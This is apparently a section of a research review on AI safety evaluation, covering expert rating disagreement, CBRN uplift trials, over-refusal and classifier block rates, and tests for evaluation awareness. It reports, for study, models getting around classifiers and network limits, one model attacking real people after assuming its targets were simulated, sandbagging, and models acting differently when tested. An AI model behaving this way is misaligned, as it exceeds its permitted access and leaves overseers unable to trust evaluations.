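| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 8 |

Agreement was poor on every factor, especially the three most relevant to safety. It also varied by subject. The average distance between a score and the panel's mean was 0.60 points for answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.46 for those about ADHD. Jafari and colleagues write that suicide and self-harm produced the most disagreement of any category, but their table shows a slightly larger average distance for answers about hallucinations.

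The reviewers disagreed most about boundaries, meaning how clearly the model explained its limits. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, including 163 of the 170 answers that a second psychiatrist gave a 4.

In interviews afterwards, the stricter psychiatrist said that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help, and in general worried first about whether an answer could hurt someone. The third psychiatrist worried more about answers so cold or generic that the user would close the chat and not try again.

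Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects coherent clinical philosophies rather than measurement error. The evidence for this is strong on boundaries, where the scores closely match the explanations, but weaker elsewhere. Only one psychiatrist represented each philosophy, so the study can't distinguish a school of thought from a personal habit. Nobody rated the same answer twice, so some of the variation could be ordinary inconsistency.

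Jafari and colleagues describe the two harm scales inconsistently, saying in one place that 5 is the best score on every factor and in another that higher harm scores mean more harm. They treat the strictest psychiatrist's high harm scores as part of a consistent outlook, but if 5 was the best score, that psychiatrist saw less harm than the others. The agreement figures are the same under either reading.

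### What averaging can fix

The usual remedy for unreliable judges is to use more of them. If one judge has reliability *r*, the average of *k* judges has reliability

*k r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r*)

With *r* = 0.2, five judges reach a reliability of 0.56 and twelve reach 0.75. The formula reproduces the table's results for three psychiatrists, and it shows how quickly the required rating time rises when agreement is low. If rating an answer on all the factors took three minutes, each psychiatrist would need 18 hours to rate the 360 answers. Raising the reliability of the boundaries score to 0.75 would take 32 psychiatrists and a total of 576 hours.

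Averaging works because judges' random mistakes tend to cancel out. If the judges disagree on principle, though, their average score has no clear meaning. Suppose half of all psychiatrists would give an answer a 4 for boundaries and the other half would give it a 2. A large panel would average about 3, a score that nobody gave and that matches neither standard. A panel of three would average above 3 half the time and below 3 the other half, so if 3 were the pass mark, whether the answer passed would depend on who was recruited.

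A constant difference in strictness between reviewers matters a great deal when the developer wants to know if a model is good enough to release, but less when the developer is only comparing two models, since a psychiatrist who gives nearly everything a 2 will hardly affect which model scores higher.

Training the experts for longer might bring their scores closer together, but Jafari and colleagues suspect that the added agreement would mostly reflect conformity. They suggest asking experts to state their approach before they start and reporting the scores separately for each approach. They also suggest treating strong disagreement as a reason for the model to behave more cautiously or for a person to review the case.

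Some disputes are easier to settle if the developer splits the question. The psychiatrists would probably agree on whether an answer reminds the user that they are talking to an AI. Whether it has to do so is a policy question, which the developer should decide openly instead of averaging the panel's ratings. Scale AI's yes-or-no questions for FORTRESS similarly leave less room for interpretation. Warmth or the likelihood of harm would be much harder to break down this way.

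### How much to rely on experts

The best argument for expert review is that it finds faults nobody thought to test for, such as Opus 5's use of calorie totals to persuade. Such a discovery doesn't show how common the fault is, but the developer can then build a test to measure that. After working with clinicians, OpenAI added automated tests for emotional reliance and mental health to its standard set.

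Experts can also make testing more realistic. The Decoder reports that before OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Clinicians, doctors tried it in 6,924 conversations from their everyday work and rated 99.6% of the answers safe and accurate. If each conversation counts once, about 28 answers did not get that rating. But expertise doesn't guarantee realism. One of the psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues pointed out that the same answer might be perfect for one patient and harmful for another, and that two raters might imagine different patients.

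Expert review is expensive. It costs much less if experts write criteria once and a grader applies them thousands of times, but the grader makes mistakes, so experts still need to check a sample of its verdicts. The expense also tends to limit how many answers experts read. This matters less when they are looking for faults, because one serious failure can justify a change.

Experts who depend on the developer for access and pay may also be reluctant to criticise it, or may never see the evidence that would justify criticism. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues note in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that most outside assessments use only public information and products. Developers who grant deeper access usually do so under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

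Outsiders with privileged access sometimes publish unwelcome results. In its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio thanks OpenAI for the opportunity to test the model and reports that it refused far fewer high-risk biology prompts than the best models, which refuse over 90%. Transluce received privileged access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to study how their chatbot apps differ from the APIs that most outsiders test. But these examples can't show how often developers have turned critics away or kept findings private.

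Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, choose their own criteria and observe a waiting period when moving between auditing and the industry. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they assess. Several co-authors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Transluce, and could benefit from greater demand for audits. This is a reason to examine the proposals carefully, but auditors' dependence on the companies they assess is still a real problem.

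Secrecy is harder to avoid, because publishing every detail of a weapons or security test could help an attacker. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors give the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a summary or redacted version. Outsiders would still have to trust the auditor about the redacted parts, but the developer would no longer be the only one vouching for them.

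## Trials in which experts grade what people achieve with a model

To judge whether Model B's answer would help a poisoner, the toxicologist had to guess what the poisoner could find out without it. An uplift trial replaces that guess with a comparison, in which experts grade what people produce with and without the model.

### How a trial is run

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest trials so far. Researchers from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights tested an unnamed model before its release. Participants played an attacker and wrote a plan involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

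Trial designers first have to decide whose abilities they are worried about. Gupta and colleagues wanted people with a little scientific training, because a beginner could not act on a model's instructions and an expert might not need them. In three of the four fields, participants needed at least one college-level course in the subject but could not have finished a degree in it. The fourth field, nuclear, had no minimum. More than 2,000 people registered and 527 took part, although the published group sizes add up to 531.

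In each field, the researchers divided participants into three groups, most with about 45 people. A control group had six hours to write a plan using a search engine, and a second group had six hours to write one with the model. The third, the crossover group, wrote a plan with the search engine on the first day and spent four hours on another day revising it with the model. Everyone in a field worked on the same scenario, with the same goal, budget and fictional attacker.

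The graders did not know who had used the model, since an expert who expects AI-assisted plans to be better may grade them more generously. Staff also removed remarks that revealed use of the model, such as references to its answers. Graders could still have recognized AI-assisted plans by the model's prose style. Asking them to guess which group each plan came from would show whether they had.

Two technical experts scored the science in each plan. Two operational experts, with backgrounds such as terrorism research or police work, scored the practical side, including the chance that the authorities would stop the attacker. If two scores were at least 3 points apart on an 11-point scale, or 30 points apart on a percentage scale, another expert graded the plan. Each plan therefore had between four and six graders. The study lists 46 technical and 32 operational experts but only 67 people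 in all. The difference would be explained if the same 11 specialists graded both the radiological and nuclear plans and were counted twice.

Gupta and colleagues call uplift material only if the difference in average scores is at least 10% of the scale and is statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction. The correction divides the usual 5% significance level by the number of comparisons, so each of 20 comparisons would have to be significant at the 0.25% level. This reduces the risk of mistaking a chance result on one of many measures for a real effect, but it also makes real effects easier to miss.

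### Expert-level instructions without uplift

The table shows the results for each field. The second column gives the share of the model's instruction that experts rated as at least equal to a specialist teacher's. The third gives the experts' average estimate of the chance that a plan made or revised with the model would get the weapon (or, in the nuclear scenario, the smuggled material) to its destination. The technical and operational experts gave separate estimates, and the table uses the lower one.

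| Field | Expert-level instruction | Estimated chance of delivery | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% | No |
| Biological | 19% | 7% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% | No |

The model gave expert-level instruction about as often in the chemical field as in the radiological one, but only the radiological plans showed material uplift. A test of instruction quality alone would have indicated similar risk in both fields. The most likely explanation is that the search engine was a better substitute for the model in chemistry, though participants may also have been worse at using what the model told them. The chemical plans improved operationally when people revised them with the model, but not by enough to count as material uplift.

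The estimated chances are much less certain than they look in the table. For the biological plans, the technical experts put the chance of delivery at 7% on average, and the operational experts at 25%. Gupta and colleagues also compared the estimates with how often real plots had got that far. The estimates for the radiological plans easily exceeded the historical rate, partly because that rate was only 7% (3 of 42 known plots), compared with 55% for chemical plots.

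After the trial, the developer added training on the weaknesses it had found and updated its content filters. In repeat tests, the model no longer exceeded the limits.

Question sets can be misleading about what a user would achieve with a model, as Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows. Beam, the company's first open-weight model, scored 61% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory work with dangerous pathogens, where 31% is enough to beat the median expert. But when ten novices had five hours to write a laboratory protocol for recreating a dangerous virus with Beam's help, nine scored zero. To benefit from a model's answers, a user has to ask for the right things, notice mistakes and put the answers together in a workable order, and question sets don't test these skills.

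### What the model is compared with

The control group is the most important part of an uplift trial, and it is often missing or incomplete. In the trial by Gupta and colleagues, the crossover group had four extra hours to revise their plans, while the control group went home after the first day, so the extra time alone might explain any improvement in the revised plans. A group that revised its plans with only a search engine would have shown whether it did. This flaw alone can't produce a finding of material uplift, though, because the researchers also required a gain among people who used the model from the start, who had the same six hours as the control group.

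The two comparisons sometimes gave different results. In at least one field, the model made a significant difference both for people writing a new plan and for people revising an old one, but in opposite directions. A trial with only one of these designs would have been misleading about how the model affects people's work.

Reflection AI compared Beam with Kimi K3, an open-weight model from China, and had no group without a model. The company wanted to know whether releasing Beam would add to the risk from models that people can already download, and a rival model is a sensible baseline for that question. The trial also puts an upper limit on uplift over no model at all. Scores could not fall below zero and the Beam group averaged 0.4, so it can't have outscored an unaided group by more than 0.4 points on average. But that limit applies only to the ten people in the group, and Reflection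 AI overstates the result when it concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift.

Anthropic used a different baseline for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Participants had 16 hours to work on a scenario about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results from Anthropic's system card. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

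If 16 hours is two working days and the estimate refers to a team of the same size, the model made the work about seven times as fast. Similarly, 27 of the 32 participants said they could not have finished in time without it. But both figures depend on people imagining how the work would have gone without the model, and participants who have just spent 16 hours working with it may not be good judges of that.

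The increase from 8.4 to 15 days is also hard to interpret, because the graders were estimating how long it would take to reproduce what the teams had submitted. A longer report with more analysis would take longer to reproduce even if it were no more useful. This may explain why the estimate rose so much while feasibility stayed low. Anthropic found the model very good at literature review and computational analysis, which take people a long time, but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

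Experts who have to imagine the baseline can also disagree widely. When Anthropic tested the earlier Claude Mythos 5.1, specialists worked with the model on dangerous scenarios and rated its uplift on a scale from 0 to 4. Two of the chemistry experts thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist. A third gave it 0, meaning it offered nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search.

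Anthropic and Frontier Design Group also ran an exercise in which every team had Mythos 5.1 but the teams differed in expertise. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the biologists were experts in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The experts' teams scored slightly higher overall, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of submission apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the expert teams on every measure. Frontier Design Group concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise.

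Five teams are too few to support that conclusion firmly. Even if the two specialist teams had come first and second, there would have been a one in ten chance of that happening by luck. Because every team used the model, we can't tell whether it closed a gap between generalists and specialists or whether the gap on this task was small to begin with. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique, encourages Anthropic to run larger human tests.

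### Ten people in each group

In the Beam trial, each model had ten users, none of whom had studied science or gone beyond an undergraduate education. Reflection AI worked with Nemesys Insights and two outside specialists on a marking scheme with 14 pass-or-fail items. These items made up 80% of the score, and the rest depended on how many of the required stages a protocol got through before failing. One expert graded all the protocols.

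The Kimi K3 group scored 6.6 on average and the Beam group 0.4, but most of the difference came from one Kimi user who scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Eight of the ten Kimi users and nine of the ten Beam users scored zero.

If the two models were equally helpful, the person who scored 56 was equally likely to end up in either group. If that person had swapped places with a Beam user who scored zero, and still scored 56, the Beam group would have averaged 6.0 and the Kimi group about 1.0, and Kimi K3 would have appeared safer. Because there was only one grader, grading that one protocol differently could also have changed the result considerably. Reflection AI acknowledges the outlier and the lack of statistical significance, but still describes the result as evidence of a slight safety advantage for Beam.

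There may also have been a real difference unrelated to how much the models knew. On SecureBio's BioTIER test, Beam refused 64.6% of the biology requests that a model should refuse, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 35.9%. If the version of Beam in the trial refused at a similar rate, its users may have scored lower because it declined to help them. That would be less reassuring than a lack of ability, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it to stop refusing.

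A simple calculation shows how little ten people per group can establish. Suppose half of each group succeeds at a task, so that the model seems to make no difference. The 95% margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 10 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 10) = 0.44

or 44 percentage points. The result would be compatible with a model that raised the success rate by 40 points, and equally with one that lowered it by 40.

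A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting a real effect. Suppose a model triples the success rate, from 10% to 30%. With ten people in each group, only about 6% of trials would show a significant difference on a standard exact test, and the rest would end with "no significant uplift". An 80% chance of detecting the effect would require about 60 people in each group.

A null result from a small trial is therefore very weak evidence that a model is safe, and a developer that wanted a reassuring result could get one by recruiting few people. Small trials can also exaggerate effects. Gupta and colleagues list a 2025 Anthropic trial with 8 to 10 people in each condition, in which scores were 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times as high with Claude Sonnet 4. In groups that small, one or two unusually good participants could account for much of the difference between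 the two models.

Small trials are more useful for showing what is possible. The Kimi user who scored 56 had no science background but wrote a protocol that satisfied a good part of the marking scheme. For a developer worried about rare but gifted attackers, that result may matter more than the average. The developer would still need an unaided group to find out how much of the score was due to the model.

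### From a plan to the laboratory

In all the trials so far, the experts graded documents. No one can ethically carry out an attack plan to see if it works, so graders have to estimate whether it would. Gupta and colleagues told their graders to score each stage as if all the earlier stages had succeeded, so a plan could get good marks for its later stages even if a real attacker would never have reached them.

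Time limits may bias the results in the other direction, because participants had only hours to work on a plan that a real attacker might have months to improve. Gupta and colleagues partly allowed for this by telling graders not to mark down brief notes if the participant could clearly have filled in the details.

Even a correct protocol doesn't give a beginner the manual skill to follow it, and much laboratory work is finding out why something failed. To test whether a model helps with either, researchers have to put people in a laboratory and give them safe tasks that need similar skills.

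In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with language models or with the internet alone. The preregistered main outcome was whether a participant completed a core set of laboratory tasks. The completion rate was 5.2% with language models and 6.6% with only the internet.

These percentages correspond to 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76. The difference is −1.4 percentage points, with a margin of about 7.5 by the same formula as before, so the interval runs from roughly −9 to +6. This rules out a very large effect, such as a rise from 6.6% to 30%, but not a near doubling of the success rate.

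The secondary results were slightly more favourable to the models. The group with language models did better on four of the five tasks, and the largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. None of the differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval, which contains the true value with 95% probability if the assumptions of the analysis are right, was 0.74 to 2.62. This is consistent with anything from a moderate hindrance to a considerable benefit.

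Participants with language models also tended to get further through the intermediate steps, which is consistent with a real but modest benefit that was rarely enough for them to finish. But Hong and colleagues decided on the pooled analysis after the trial, so it is better suited to suggesting what to test next than to proving an effect.

### Why the results differ

The outcome being measured explains some of the largest differences. Gupta and colleagues list another 2026 study, by Arora and colleagues, in which 57 novices did biology tasks on a computer. With help from language models, they were 4.16 times as accurate. The models included Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4, all from about the same period as those in the laboratory trial, so newer models can't explain the larger effect. More likely, language models help a great deal with finding and working through information, but much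 of the advantage disappears when people have to use their hands.

Task difficulty also matters. When nearly everyone fails, as in the Beam trial and the full laboratory workflow, a model can help people substantially without changing the final success rate. Scoring partial progress makes these gains visible. Gupta and colleagues scored every stage of a plan separately, which gave them more chances to find a difference.

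Participants' expertise can raise or lower how much a model helps them. Experts can gain less from its basic knowledge because they already have much of it, but they are better at spotting its mistakes. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1, the model made scaling errors by factors of ten or more and gave figures that turned out to be guesses. People who knew how to challenge the model were more likely to catch its errors, while others carried them into their plans. Results from novices may therefore be a poor guide to how much a model would help a trained biologist working outside their speciality, who knows enough to question it and still has a lot to learn from it.

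The results also go out of date quickly. Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025 and published in February 2026, and developers have since released several generations of stronger models. Written exercises are faster, which is one reason Anthropic could test Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 within about two months of each other. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 was only a modest improvement, but doubts that this kind of exercise would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

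A slow laboratory trial and a fast written exercise could be more useful together if the same participants did both. Researchers could then check whether the people who wrote the best plans also did best in the laboratory, and use that relationship to interpret scores from written exercises with later models. The relationship might change as models improve, so researchers would have to repeat the laboratory trial from time to time. Reflection AI is in the early stages of laboratory trials for its more capable models.

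## Whether test results hold in real use

A laboratory trial can show whether a written exercise predicts what people achieve in practice. Once a model is in use, its developer can check other safety tests by comparing their results with how the deployed model behaves. This is often hard because developers tend to count different things before and after release.

### Blocks in live products

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that the model's safety classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 wrongly declined only 0.01% of acceptable requests through the API. These figures can both be right because the first is the share of sessions in which a classifier triggered, while the second is the share of acceptable requests that the model declined.

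The 0.01% refusal rate includes only refusals by the model itself, because the test left out the classifiers. When a classifier triggers, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice, which means many blocked users still receive help.

The 5% also includes blocks that stopped real misuse, and Anthropic doesn't say how many were mistakes. The figure is a share of sessions, which can contain many requests. If every session had 20 requests, each with the same independent chance of triggering a classifier, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests.

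An average across all users is a poor guide to what any one group experiences. Anthropic set Fable 5 to pass most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, so a biologist would have far more requests passed on than a novelist. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that even the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch in launch week, though the question soon got a normal answer.

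Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* reports that Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early use. Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. If those two fields accounted for nearly all the blocks, roughly three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were in cybersecurity (0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%).

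Classifiers could block fewer requests because they make fewer mistakes, because the policy allows more, or because they miss more attacks. According to ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 'sets a new standard for coding'*, Fable 5.1 had 60% fewer false positives than before, partly because Anthropic had begun to let users search for software vulnerabilities. The number of blocks can't confirm Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's, because that claim is about attacks that get through.

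### Tests built from real conversations

OpenAI has published failure rates from live use alongside test scores, so outsiders can see how well the tests predict live failures. One of its tests, Challenging Prompts, consists of real prompts that had previously drawn bad answers from a model. The live rates come from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, who used a grader model to label samples of ChatGPT conversations. Each arrow in the table runs from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4.

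| Subject | Unsafe answers, Challenging Prompts | Unsafe answers per 100,000, live | Simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.1% → 2.9% | 24.9 → 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 7.7% → 0.0% | 13.2 → 11.4 | 12.0 |
| Hate | 2.1% → 5.7% | 17.8 → 39.0 | 25.1 |
| Extremism | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.8 → 4.6 | 1.3 |
| Self-harm | 4.7% → 1.3% | 5.0 → 3.7 | 5.5 |

GPT-5.4's failure rate for violent wrongdoing was about 180 times as high on Challenging Prompts as in live use, which is unsurprising for a set of hard cases. It's more worrying that the test sometimes failed to show the direction of change in live use. Failures on violent wrongdoing rose in the test but fell by a third in live use. On extremism, the test found no failures in either model, while the live rate rose more than fivefold.

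The forecasts in the last column come from a method called deployment simulation. OpenAI takes real conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying details, cuts each one off after a user's message and has the new model write the next answer. The sample is meant to represent ordinary use, so the share of bad answers can be used directly as a forecast. Among subjects where the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 12 times out of 13, compared with 7 out of 13 for Challenging Prompts.

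The simulation was less impressive when compared with simply assuming that each rate would stay the same. Its forecasts were closer for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, which included forms of deception, though it did better where rates had changed a lot. Its worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the live rate was 35.2. They also revised their forecasts after GPT-5.4's release, although before anyone on the team had looked at the live results.

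Both of OpenAI's methods miss some failures. A prompt can enter a set like Challenging Prompts only if a person or an automatic check noticed the bad answer, and a user who got what they wanted from a harmful answer has no reason to report it. The simulation avoids that problem but leaves out business accounts, the API, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. Even with a million conversations, it would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations.

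The same grader labels both the simulated and the live answers. If it misses some kind of dangerous advice, it will miss it in both, and the forecast will look accurate even though both rates are too low.

Outside researchers can't access private conversations, but they can run a rougher version on public ones. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat. Its forecasts were within roughly a factor of three of the live rates on average, and 95% fell within a factor of about 11. The errors were far larger for failures involving agents, which carry out tasks using software tools. WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024 and contains little such use.

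### What monitoring of internal use adds

Developers' own staff often use a new model before the public does, and monitoring that use can reveal problems nobody wrote a test for. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model occasionally tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions and, more rarely, tried to access a service illegitimately. These attempts were aimed at finishing the user's task. They occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, which could still mean nearly 100 per million.

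Internal monitoring gives much better evidence about how the model behaves when working with employees than about how it responds to the public. Few employees will be in a mental health crisis or trying to poison a neighbour's dog, so monitoring can't replace refusal tests or clinical review. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that the company's internal use reflects how its researchers work, and that monitors can miss misbehaviour. Safeguards also limit measurement, because when a filter stops an action, the developer doesn't find out what the model would have done next.

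Incidents found this way can improve the tests. OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after several incidents, then turned the observed failures into new tests. OpenAI found that improving the model on those tests also made the model safer in live use, a kind of confirmation that many test scores lack.

### From a percentage to a number of answers

Even a low failure rate can produce many harmful answers in a popular product. The expected number is

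harmful answers = messages × share that are harmful requests × share of those answered harmfully

Suppose a product receives a billion messages a day, of which 100,000 (one in 10,000) are harmful requests. If the model answers 3.66% of them harmfully, as Opus 5 did in Anthropic's API test, it gives 3,660 harmful answers a day.

The example assumes that real harmful requests are as difficult as those in the test, that the grader made no mistakes, and that no classifier intervenes. The share of harmful requests is also a guess, because developers rarely publish it. The table shows how much the result changes with that share. The last column uses Opus 5's failure rate on claude.ai.

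| Share of messages that are harmful requests | Harmful answers a day at 3.66% | Harmful answers a day at 1.46% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 366 | 146 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3,660 | 1,460 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 36,600 | 14,600 |
| 1 in 100 | 366,000 | 146,000 |

The claude.ai configuration cuts the total by 60%, but the highest plausible value for the share in the first column is a thousand times the lowest. Without knowing that share, even a very precise failure rate gives only a vague idea of the number of harmful answers.

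OpenAI's live figures suggest that one in 10,000 may be too low. A billion answers from GPT-5.4 would include 159,000 that the grader marked unsafe for violent wrongdoing alone, a rate of 15.9 per 100,000. But the companies use different models and rules, and at such a low rate many of the flagged answers could be false alarms.

People who try again change the picture in another way. If each attempt has an independent 3.66% chance of success, someone who makes *k* attempts has a chance of

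1 − (1 − 0.0366)ᵏ

of getting at least one harmful answer. That is 17% after 5 attempts, 31% after 10 and just over half after 19. If the 100,000 harmful messages came from 10,000 people trying ten times each, the model would still give about 3,660 harmful answers, but almost a third of those people would get one.

Real attempts aren't independent. A model that reliably refuses a particular request will still refuse it the tenth time, while a user who learns from each refusal may succeed more often than the formula predicts. Repeated attempts also give account monitoring more to detect, an advantage that single-message tests can't measure.

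### When the model recognises a test

The comparisons so far have assumed that a model treats a test request as it would treat the same request from a user. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, undermines that assumption. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, any test of its behaviour can give a result that is too good or too bad.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. It may not have been convinced that it was. To interpret the figure, we would also need to know how often the model considers the same possibility with real users.

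Williams and colleagues gave transcripts from GPT-5.2 to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test. The copy classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from every group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of live conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Obvious clues included exam-style questions. Without such a prompt, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being tested much less often, in 1.2% of cases in one group of alignment tests and 26.8% in another, compared with 0.018% in live use.

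A model's ability to recognise a test matters for safety only if it changes what the model does. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned being tested less often and misbehaved more, which suggests that its ordinary test results overstated how well it behaves.

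OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026) compared how six models handled warnings during agent tasks in a test and in similar real work, and all six did worse in the test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports gaps of 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

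The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to explain much of this. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly inferred that they were supposed to respect warnings, but in only 22.8% when they inferred that they were supposed to resist malicious instructions planted in the task, presumably because they took the genuine warning for a trick. When Hsu and Arnesen told the models only that they were being tested, the results did not change significantly, but naming the right or wrong aim moved them strongly in opposite directions. The size of the gap is uncertain because the study used six models and the test cases only approximately matched the real ones.

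The results of a small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 fit Hsu and Arnesen's explanation quite well, although they seem at first to conflict with it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that the model took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line in the prompt mentioned a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The results fit the explanation because the added line revealed what the test measured as well as that it was a test. The work took a couple of days, the main comparison used one test environment, and the author calls the work very tentative.

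### Refusals and answers to experts

These experiments studied how models behave as agents. None measured whether evaluation awareness changes refusal rates or the answers experts receive, and it could shift either one in either direction.

A blunt request for help with a crime looks like a test question, and a model that recognised it as one might refuse more firmly than it would with a real user. The published harmless response rate would then be too high. But a model might also comply because it concludes that nobody can get hurt. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in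 situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

Expert reviewers may underestimate a model's ability if the model holds back when a case looks like a test, which is known as sandbagging. An invented patient or a fictional attacker contains clues that are missing from a doctor's everyday question. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic's 2026 risk report treats sandbagging as a possibility, including in tests of dangerous abilities. Anthropic's monitoring of Opus 5 in internal use found no cases of it, but that doesn't rule it out in those tests.

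A developer could investigate refusals fairly easily by putting the same requests into an obvious test format and into the middle of realistic conversations, then comparing the refusal rates. Telling the model in some runs what the test measures would show whether the format or the perceived aim causes any difference.

### How developers respond

The main response is to make tests more realistic. Anthropic bases some scenarios on real internal transcripts and gives them realistic infrastructure. OpenAI replays real conversations, which is harder to do for agents because OpenAI must also simulate the replies of the software they use. Williams and colleagues gave their simulator aids including the original conversation, the relevant code and records of similar replies. A model asked to pick the real run from a pair then chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, almost exactly as often as if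 it had guessed. Without those aids, it chose the simulated run only 11.6% of the time.

OpenAI warns, however, that a new generation of models may recognise a test setting as artificial even if the previous generation did not, so it has begun to track directly how behaviour differs between tests and live use. In the study of warnings, models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real work. The test was therefore useful for comparing models, even though its scores did not match their performance in real work.

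Developers also check a model's written reasoning for signs that it knows it is being tested, but a model may recognise a test without writing that down. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion that it was being tested more often than earlier models did. For that model, Anthropic also relied on monitoring during training, internal transcripts, outside testing and studies of the model's internal workings.

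Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model reasoned that the setting was simulated. OpenAI's results limit that advice without contradicting it. A failure in a test shows that the model can behave badly when it misreads a situation, which could also happen with a real user. To learn how often that will happen, the developer needs data from live use.

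## Rules for turning results into a release decision

Developers have to decide whether to release a model before they have much data from live use. When they decide, they usually have refusal rates, expert findings and perhaps a win rate. These measure different things and can support different decisions, so developers need a rule for combining them.

### Ability first, then safeguards

For severe risks, such as help with weapons, developers first test what the model can do, using a helpful-only version where they can. If the model has a dangerous ability, or if nobody can rule that out, the developer has to show that the safeguards are good enough. Refusals count as evidence that the safeguards work, although they interfere with tests of ability.

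Anthropic used refusals in both ways when it tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. It measured how often the model refused dangerous requests, and found that the refusals made it much less useful for clearly harmful purposes. It also used internal techniques to get answers without refusals, to estimate what a helpful-only version would do. Anthropic warned that this estimate might be too low, because a model trained to be harmless may hedge even when it doesn't refuse.

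Expert findings can help show whether a model has a dangerous ability or whether its safeguards work, depending on which version the expert tested. If a toxicologist gets nothing dangerous out of a helpful-only model, the model probably lacks the ability. The same result from the finished product may instead mean that the safeguards worked.

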